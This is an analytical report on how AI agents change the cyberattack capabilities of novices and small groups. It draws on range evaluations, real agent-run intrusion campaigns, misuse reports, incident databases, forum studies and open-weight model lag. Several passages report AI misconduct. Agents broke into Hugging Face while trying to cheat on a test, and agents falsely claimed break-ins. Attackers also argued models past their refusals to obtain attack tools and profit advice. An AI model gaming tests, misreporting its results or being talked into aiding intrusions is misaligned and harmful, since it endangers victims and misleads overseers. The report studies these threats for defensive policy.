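The participants in this study had more relevant experience than those in RAND's, the AI could act instead of only giving advice, and the task was open-ended. Because all three differed at once and the study had no novices for comparison, we can't tell how much of the larger gain came from the participants' skill.

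A large hacking contest provides some evidence that AI helps experienced teams more than less-skilled ones. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports results from 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. AI brought large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less-skilled ones. The comparison was not randomised, so teams that used agents may have differed from the others in other ways. The figures also come from Hack The Box, which published the contest's results.

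### The same challenges without the human

RAND's participants used AI as a chatbot, so they had to describe their problem, carry out the suggestion, understand the result and ask again. An agent does all of this itself, so a beginner doesn't have to interpret an error message or know which question to ask next.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had up to eight hours, and almost none solved the harder challenges. The researchers included no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when programs stopped responding.

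Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out complex attacks of this kind. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it on novices. RAND's researchers wrote the prompts, and they knew each challenge had a solution. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target system.

Still, the original trial is a poor guide to what beginners can do now. It found that people using chatbots could seldom complete the harder chains, but the retest shows that those chains no longer require a person to do most of the work.

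### Complete simulated intrusions

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) report results on three ranges of increasing difficulty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs on the third.

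| Simulated network | Model | Complete intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small company | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial site | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a well-secured research company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
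| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Small improvements in an agent's success rate at each step help explain how agents can go from never finishing such an attack to finishing it often. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that succeeded at 95% of individual steps would finish all 32 only 19% of the time, while one that succeeded at about 98.4% would finish 60% of the time.

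AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks, using the time a human expert would need as the length of each task. It estimates the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The exact pace is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

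The first two ranges were easier to attack than real networks in important ways. The model began with access to the network, nobody tried to stop it, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI had also planted weaknesses for the model to find.

Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, removed some of these advantages. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, gave it stronger protection and did not deliberately include a way to break in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the models only an objective, and that they ran experiments and built their own tools to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful run. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

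Even so, the test left out much of what protects a real organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had disabled one of the usual Windows defences for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human steering the agent might have improved the models' results.

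One intrusion took place outside a simulation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, with no human attacker directing them.

### From assisting attackers to replacing their labour

With an agent that completes intrusions alone, the number of attacks a small group can attempt would depend mainly on its money and its access to a suitable model. At $168 per run, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts at a network like Zero Energy.

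This also affects whether AI helps novices more than experts. If an agent can break into a network alone, the user's skill hardly matters. Otherwise, the result depends on whether the user can see what went wrong and redirect the agent, as Yu and colleagues' participants did.

Whether AI narrows the gap between novice and expert attackers may depend on the target. In an invented example, a novice without AI breaks into 1% of weakly defended networks and no strongly defended ones, while an expert breaks into 60% and 10%. A novice who leaves the work to an AI agent breaks into 90% of the weak networks and none of the strong ones, while an expert who guides the agent breaks into 95% and 30%. AI therefore cuts the gap from 59 percentage points to 5 on weak networks but widens it from 10 points to 30 on strong ones. Better agents would also narrow the gap on networks that now require an expert.

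A complete intrusion is only part of most crimes. Someone still has to choose a victim, turn the access into money and avoid arrest, and none of these tests included that work. The tests also don't show how often a novice with a current agent would succeed against an actively defended network. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker, and RAND's retest had no human participants. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including active defenders in future tests, although this would make the tests more expensive and their results dependent on the defenders' skill.

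## What do recorded cyberattacks show about lone and small-group attackers?

In late September 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and they did almost everything else. By mid-October they had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, names the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins among the victims.

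The attacks succeeded on about 8% of the targeted sites. The security researcher who discovered the campaign estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of AI, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per success, not counting servers and the attacker's own time. At that price, a criminal willing to break into any weak shop can afford to fail most of the time. The low success rate would matter much more to someone trying to get into one particular company.

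A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. A hundred break-ins, one after another, would have taken about 2,300 hours, but the campaign had been running for only about 500. The agents were faster because many of them worked at once, which a lone human hacker cannot do.

Much about the campaign remains unknown, including the damage. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. But the harm may come later. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), Snorre Fagerland, who found the campaign, writes that the attacker seemed to want lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from it afterwards.

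The number of attackers is also uncertain. Reuters describes one hacker, while Fagerland calls the same operation a "group" and connects it to 14 control panels and more than 1,100 attack projects. Either one person with enough automation or a small team could have run all of that.

Some of the successes may not be real, because AI agents sometimes report breaking in when they have not. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a separate campaign in which agents kept receiving tasks based on one unsupported claim of success, even though more than 27 follow-up tests failed. That campaign also achieved several confirmed breaches. In the October case, at least four companies acknowledged an incident, so the agents did not invent the whole list.

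Other attackers using AI agents have clearly stolen valuable data. According to Claims Journal, the security firm Gambit documented a series of attacks in September 2026 that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 credit card records. A month earlier, it had found Russian-speaking extortionists using an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations.

### A beginner and 14 companies

The October campaign reveals little about the hacker's own skill, but a case from June 2026 reveals more because investigators recovered the attacker's conversations with his AI agents. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code, and breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker typically gave a vague order such as "recon this" and let the agent work out the rest.

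The attacker made several mistakes that a professional would probably have avoided. He ran the agents on someone else's server, and the owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's entire working folder and gave it to OALABS. He had also asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education. Later he confirmed his home internet address to the agent while checking whether someone had hacked him. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the investigators believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

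The hacker may not have made any money. Claude ranked the victims by how much their data might be worth, and BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that he tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. But the logs contain no confirmation that he sold any data or stole any funds. The agents refused most often when he asked how to profit from what he had taken, though he eventually got a list of suggestions. AI seems to have helped him much more with breaking in than with staying hidden or getting paid. Many of the criminals who rented ransomware before AI agents existed also failed to make money from their attacks.

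He may have been more capable than the word "novice" suggests. His folder contained several copies of Claude Code he had taken from other people, so he had apparently broken into their computers too, though he may have used AI for those break-ins as well. Either way, he was more persistent than most beginners. The 14 companies had to deal with an intruder whether or not he profited.

Anthropic had reported a similar case in August 2025. A criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, using Claude Code to search for vulnerable systems, keep track of stolen login details and plan extortion from the stolen data. The October 2026 campaign breached about six times that number in three weeks. However, the 2025 attacker stole data and demanded ransoms, while some of the later victims lost little or nothing of value, so harm probably grew less than the number of victims did.

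### Does the attacker's skill still matter?

A few striking cases can't show whether unskilled attackers in general are becoming more dangerous. Anthropic tried to find out in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

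Anthropic devised the score to measure how concerned defenders should be about an account. It adds three components: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Many traditional risk formulas multiply such components, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Anthropic chose addition so that an account could still score highly when one component was missing. Someone who builds working malware with Claude can therefore receive a high score even without a known victim. Guru and colleagues say the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

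Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. By a rough calculation, the share of riskier accounts would have risen from 33% to 56% without any change in attackers if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as likely to catch and document those accounts, relative to milder ones. Better detection seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the published figures don't rule it out. As another sign of change, Guru and colleagues report that more low- and medium-skilled users were asking for help inside networks they had already entered.

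The study's most relevant finding for small groups is that technical skill had little connection with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the other components. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before making this comparison so that they weren't partly comparing skill with itself.

Anthropic included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, which could have weakened the correlation with skill. A beginner who asked a few questions and gave up would probably have left too little evidence to be included, so the beginners in the sample may be the ones whom AI helped most.

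Cisco Talos, a security research group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026 after studying AI logs that hackers had accidentally exposed. It found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Beginners could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but the tools had limited functions and the beginners could do little to improve them. Skilled attackers built far more effective systems.

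Someone with little understanding of programming used AI to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model produced the basic tool but then began refusing requests, so the person had to argue with it again to get each repair.

Another case involved an experienced bulk emailer who was weak at programming. AI built and ran most of his mailing system, often with no more guidance than "u do it". But much of AI's work was fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused, and a check that email providers use to verify senders failed throughout the recorded period. Talos still judged that AI had greatly extended what he could do. He resembles the product developers at Procter & Gamble who used AI to work in a colleague's field, because he could not have written the software but knew enough about email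 to notice implausible results.

The two findings partly measure different things. Anthropic rated how concerning an account's activity was, whereas Talos judged the quality of what people built. A beginner and an expert may ask for equally concerning help, and the expert may get much more from it. But Talos drew its conclusion from a collection of cases and did not publish a correlation to compare with Anthropic's. RAND's randomised trial can't settle the question either, because its estimates for novices and technical participants were too uncertain to compare.

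Attackers of all levels used commercial models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the people in the Talos study relied mostly on closed models, whose developers control access. In principle, those developers could have seen the activity that Talos later found in the exposed logs.

### Have individuals caught up with states?

Anthropic went further in its September 2026 misuse report, saying that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. According to the company, a politically motivated hacker, unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

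Some of the attacks were large. In the spring of 2026, a single French speaker attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A Russian-speaking criminal targeted about 30 AI companies in four days.

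The same report shows that states are automating their work too. A Russian espionage group used AI to choose targets, send deceptive messages, maintain its software and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Human operators intervened mainly to improve the instructions that drove the process. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, took the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

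Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the claim that small actors can do more than before. It gives much less support to the claim that they have closed the gap with states, because testing that requires comparing how much each side gained. The number of victims is also a poor way to compare the espionage group with criminals who attack whatever is easiest, because the value of the group's targets to a government depended on the war in Ukraine.

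An earlier campaign shows the same problem. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few. The hacker of October 2026 attacked about 40 times as many targets. But the earlier group chose large technology companies, banks and government agencies, which are harder to enter than most online shops and may be worth far more to the attacker. Anthropic says that every kind of attacker it investigated in 2026 had adopted the way of working it first described in that group, which shows how quickly a method can spread.

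Some operations can't be clearly classed as the work of a state or of an independent group. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage team that targeted about 50 organisations and searched for unknown flaws in security products. Two of its members were university undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. They may have been working for a state, hoping to sell to one, or building a reputation.

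AI may make such cases more common. Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This suggests that small groups may now be able to carry out more sophisticated attacks. It also weakens the evidence about these groups, because investigators used to rely partly on sophistication to tell a lone hacker from a state agency. Anthropic also cautions that the cases it reports are not typical misuse.

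### What do counts of incidents measure?

The most complete public list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), records 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. In the table, "AI did attack work" means that AI carried out at least part of the attack autonomously or semi-autonomously, rather than assisting a person.

| | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
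|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Reports in which AI only assisted a person rose from 67 in 2025 to 98 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, while reports in which AI carried out attack work rose sixfold. Most of the growth therefore came from uses of AI that could replace an attacker's labour.

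The list's compilers warn that they count published reports, which show only what people noticed and wrote up. They grade the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. Only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. Most of the others rest on one organisation's account, often from a company that sells AI or security services. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) warns that security companies have a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

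The number of recorded attacks can also rise when researchers pay more attention. In September 2026, Gambit mentioned that an attacker had used Cairn, a free system for coordinating AI agents. Fagerland then searched the internet for unprotected Cairn control panels and, within days, found more than 20 that looked malicious. Some of that activity might have gone unreported if he had not known what to look for.

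The way investigators find cases probably makes small criminals look more prominent than they are. Fagerland, OALABS and Talos all learned about attackers who had left their files or control panels exposed. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the panels, and assumed that state hackers would know how to secure theirs. Suppose 100 lone attackers and 100 state teams use AI, and 10% of the lone attackers but 1% of the state teams expose their work. Investigators would then find ten lone attackers for every state team. Investigators are also less likely to find careful lone attackers, who may be the most dangerous ones.

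Other biases lower the count. Victims can rarely tell whether an intruder used AI, and many never disclose an attack. AI companies also can't see attacks that use open-weight models.

The totals also don't separate small groups from large ones. The list includes Russian and Chinese state hackers who used ChatGPT in 2024, as well as a suspected case involving Japanese teenagers. It counts each operation once, so a campaign with 100 victims adds as much to the total as an attempt to deceive one company. A better measure would record the number of attackers and the damage they did, but investigators often know neither.

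### What criminals tell one another

If AI had made hacking easy for amateurs, there should be many success stories on the forums where they exchange tools and advice. Hughes and colleagues looked for such stories in 97,895 discussions on criminal forums, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. They used software to group the discussions by topic and closely analysed about 3,200. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

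They found a lot of interest in AI, but little evidence that it had helped unskilled people become hackers. Chatbots marketed for crime attracted many requests for free access but few reports that they worked. People who got useful code from AI could usually program already, and many were using AI for their day jobs or hobbies. One user explained that without a basic understanding of code, "you won't know what part of the code broke".

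Hughes and colleagues suggest that beginners had little need for AI, because they could already copy ready-made tools or rent a complete criminal service. They also argue that learning to hack is partly social. Newcomers want friends, status and a place in the community, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

AI made more difference in schemes that depend on volume and seldom pay well. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run fake social media accounts and keep up conversations in romance scams, though they still had to edit the output and avoid detection themselves. AI also hurt some of these businesses. Google's AI summaries reduced the number of visitors to spam sites, and scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead.

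The researchers later extended their data to cover the months up to July 2026, when coding agents improved greatly. They found that forum members began adopting Claude on a large scale in January, but mostly for ordinary programming that supported an illegal business. Beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful. Others said they had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it, much like the software developers who released more apps without attracting more users.

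Forum posts may miss the most successful criminals, since someone who has found an easy way to break into companies has good reason not to share it with competitors. Hughes and colleagues reply that forum members gain status by showing off new methods, and that sellers would advertise anything that worked. They did see plenty of such advertising in fields where AI was changing the business, such as fake accounts.

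That reply is persuasive about amateurs as a group, but less so about individuals. The attacker who breached 14 companies was active in February 2026, during the study period, and had no need to discuss his methods on a forum. The study also excludes state hackers and organised crime groups, and it ended before that autumn's attacks.

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures. In "vibercrime", AI lets more people into cybercrime but leaves the criminal economy much as it was. In the "stand-alone complex", one person can use packaged AI to do the work of an entire criminal gang. By mid-2026, the forums looked much more like vibercrime. The October campaign resembles the stand-alone complex in that a few lines of instruction produced about 100 break-ins. But agents have not been shown to handle the rest of a gang's work, including selling the data and laundering the money.

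### Have losses risen?

Ransomware offers some of the best available evidence on harm, because criminals publish victims' names and researchers can trace many payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, showing that the number of victims rose by 50% in 2025 while payments fell by 8% to $820 million.

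On those figures, average income per victim fell by about 39% (0.92 / 1.5 = 0.61). Chainalysis expects to identify more payments, which could bring the total to $900 million or more. That would roughly match the previous year's total, but income per victim would still be down by about a third.

The number of ransomware victims kept growing in 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 6,256 in the first half of the year, 45% more than in the same period of 2025. The AI incident list has only 177 attacks, but the two lists count different things, and many ransomware attackers may have used AI without anyone noticing.

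More attacks with less income from each is roughly what we would expect if AI were bringing in many weak attackers, if victims had better backups, or if established criminals had moved on to smaller companies that can't pay as much. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

Arete, a company that helps organisations respond to attacks, says that three established names, Akira, Qilin and INC Ransom, still made up more than a third of its ransomware and extortion cases in the first half of 2026. Lone beginners don't seem to have taken over ransomware, although one name can cover dozens of separate crews that rent the same software.

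Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 people whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous 12 months. Attackers got in through malicious email or phishing in half of the incidents, and through software flaws in 18%, down from 32% the year before. If the total number of attacks grew by 45%, as Flashpoint's count suggests, then for every 100 attacks the year before there would now be 145, and the number through software flaws would have fallen from 32 to about 26.

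Skilled AI agents would probably increase that kind of attack, so the survey is evidence that they were not yet driving ransomware. It fits better with the British forecast that AI would help low-skilled hackers most with phishing, although the survey did not establish how many of the emails AI had written. Because it covers the preceding year, the survey is also a poor guide to methods that became common only during 2026.

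Ransom payments don't measure most of the harm from ransomware. The Record reports that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times what all ransomware victims are known to have paid that year. Because losses are so uneven, a single attack can do more damage than thousands of smaller ones, and total damage can rise or fall sharply even if the number of attackers stays the same.

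Official crime statistics and insurance claims can capture costs that ransom payments miss, such as lost production and repairs. But they could show a shift toward small groups only if they also recorded how many people carried out each attack and whether AI did work that would once have required more people. A victim who finds an intruder in the network usually can't tell whether the commands came from one person, a team or an unsupervised AI agent.

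## How soon do small groups get the most capable models?

Most of the hackers whose AI logs Cisco Talos studied used commercial models. Small groups can't afford to train comparable models, so their access lag depends mostly on what large developers release and with what restrictions. Access lag is the time between a capability first existing and small groups being able to use it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

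In 2017, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms, which have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model than before, so the developers with the largest budgets keep reaching new levels first. The idea comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which described the same two effects for models that need less data.

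Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $800 million today, and the cost halves every year. A large developer spends $200 million on its best model, while a small group could spend $200,000.

| Years from now | Cost of the dangerous ability | Can the developer afford it? | Can the small group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | No | No |
| 2 | $200 million | Yes | No |
| 7 | $6.25 million | Yes | No |
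| 12 | About $195,000 | Yes | Yes |

The small group can afford the dangerous ability ten years after the developer, because the developer's budget is 1,000 times as large and the cost, which halves every year, has to halve about ten times to fall 1,000-fold. If the cost halved every three months, the wait would be two and a half years. By year 12 the small group can afford the dangerous ability, although the developer's $200 million is then about 1,000 times what that ability costs and its best model will probably be far more capable than the group's.

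Developers also keep raising their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the developer in the example doubled its spending every year, it would reach the dangerous ability after one year instead of two, while the small group would still reach it after twelve. The lag can therefore grow just because the leader has sped up, even if the small group gets the ability no later than before.

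Pilz and colleagues add that smaller actors catch up on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains in accuracy hardly matter. The same may be true of some crimes. Once a cheap model can write a fraudulent email that victims can't tell from a real one, a fraudster gains little from a better model.

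Few small groups would train a model, though. They can pay to use one, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the price of using a model of a given quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. They can also download a model once its developer publishes the weights, so the small group in the example gets the ability that day instead of waiting for training costs to fall.

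### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it matched a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

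Most other estimates of the lag from 2026 are longer. Epoch AI averaged the lag over January to May, using an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only computer attacks. Barry assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

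| Estimate | Abilities tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, April | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, summer | Computer attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates differ partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. As a rough check, open models were 8 points behind on the index on average. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so that gap is about seven months of progress.

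Open models' lag in hacking ability may have shrunk and then grown again. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and a shorter one of 4 to 7 months later. But it warned that open models might not soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Barry found a longer lag in October, which would fit that warning, although Barry and UK AISI used different tests.

The best open models are too large for a home computer. Tunguz (2026) puts Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, at 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of more than 40 top gaming graphics cards. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one of these cards, costing under $2,500, could run models as capable as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Open models of any size were then about three months behind the best models on average,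 so limiting the size to fit one card added roughly three to nine months to the lag. Epoch AI's estimate is more than a year old, and it thought the practical lag might be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

People willing to use someone else's computers can skip this second wait. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against $85 with comparable closed models. Money is seldom the obstacle at those prices, or at the roughly $50 per breached shop that the hacker of October 2026 paid.

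Privacy is a better reason to want a model that runs at home, but most small groups would have to rent servers to run the strongest open models, and the hosting company usually knows who paid. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* therefore goes too far, at least for those models, when it argues that local models have made it impossible to detect misuse for weapons of mass destruction.

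### Why the benchmark gap can mislead

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag behind closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. This may be because developers of open models tune them more heavily to well-known tests. An attacker's target is more like a secret test than a public one, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to real attacks.

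Published comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released. If a company has a capability for five months before releasing it, and an open model matches the release four months later, the access lag is nine months, but a benchmark comparison would show four.

An average score can also hide a large gap at the hardest step. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested how far models could get in exploiting 41 known software flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leading open model. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, control of the target program, for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 never did, so its improvement over GLM-5.2 would not have helped someone who needed that control.

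Yet Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a small company, in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try many weakly protected companies, so a model can be months behind and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's research, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

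The gap also varies with the kind of work. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, but about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. UK AISI agreed with the February comparison for short tasks, but found that GLM-5.2 only matched a model from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. The institute cautions that its results can't be extended to other fields.

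Biology is the largest unknown. Open models already do well on written tests, but scores on such tests were a poor guide to how much AI helped beginners in Active Site's laboratory study. Researchers have not yet measured a laboratory benefit from closed models, so they cannot measure how long open models take to match it.

### Distillation

A developer can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any written reasoning, and trains its own model to respond the same way. This is cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models made by training existing open ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its much larger R1 model. Some were small enough to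 run on a gaming graphics card, so distillation can also shorten the second wait, between the best open models and comparable ones that run at home.

In the earlier example, if copying a stronger model's answers cut the cost of the dangerous ability to a quarter, the small group could afford it after 10 years instead of 12. The leading developer would not get this saving, because it would have no stronger model to copy.

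Distillation has limits that matter for dangerous skills. Developers can't distill a stronger model until they have access to it, so withholding it also delays any models distilled from it. If the stronger model refuses dangerous requests, it gives no answers to them that developers could use for training. General skills such as programming and planning still carry over, and they account for much of the danger in hacking. A distilled model may also do well on questions like those it was trained on but badly on unfamiliar ones, which is another reason a benchmark might understate the gap.

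### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could use that time to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or help power grid operators improve their security.

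Toner's argument depends on the difference between following the most advanced AI and keeping one fixed ability away from terrorists. A government can do the first by watching the few companies with enormous computing budgets. To do the second, it has to watch more people every year, because the cost of that ability keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes the related point that nuclear controls were very costly but could be enforced to some extent because every bomb depends on a scarce physical material.

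*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar view for different reasons. It argues that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as more companies develop it, and that these controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. It calls for governments to put more effort into reducing the harm that a given level of spread would cause.

Toner still supports temporary restrictions. She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delay the release of open models that match the frontier, or forecast dangerous abilities earlier. Earlier forecasts could add more time than delays. Suppose a water company needs 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment, and open models gain an ability five months after closed ones. If the company starts work when closed models gain the ability, it will be exposed for 13 months. If a reliable forecast lets it start a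 year earlier, it will be exposed for one month.

Z.ai tried the first approach on a small scale. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is enough time to fix some flaws, but very little for an organisation that takes years to replace its equipment.

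The most serious objection to relying on the buffer is that it may be too short, as Toner herself concedes. She doubts that society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also notes that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

It can also be hard to tell when the buffer has begun. In 2025 Toner judged that it had already started for models that could help novices make known pathogens. Active Site's trial that summer found no clear benefit in the laboratory, so her warning may have come well before the ability did. An early warning gives people more time to prepare, but officials are less likely to spend billions of dollars on an ability that nobody has demonstrated. If they wait for proof, much of the buffer will be gone. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may not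 find every dangerous ability in their models before the public does, and propose that governments require developers to test for such abilities and share what they learn.

Preparation also works better against some threats than others. Pilz and colleagues expect that leading developers can often use their better models to protect people from weaker ones, and giving defenders early access is one way to do so. But they doubt this would be enough in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If they are right, a government may have to restrict the ability itself, despite the drawbacks that Toner describes.

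### Who do safeguards keep out?

For closed models, the lag depends on what the user wants. A fraudster who needs polite emails in good English can use the newest model on the day it comes out, because the request looks like ordinary office work. Someone who wants help with a virus may never get it from that model. Developers' safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) therefore delay some harmful projects a great deal and others hardly at all.

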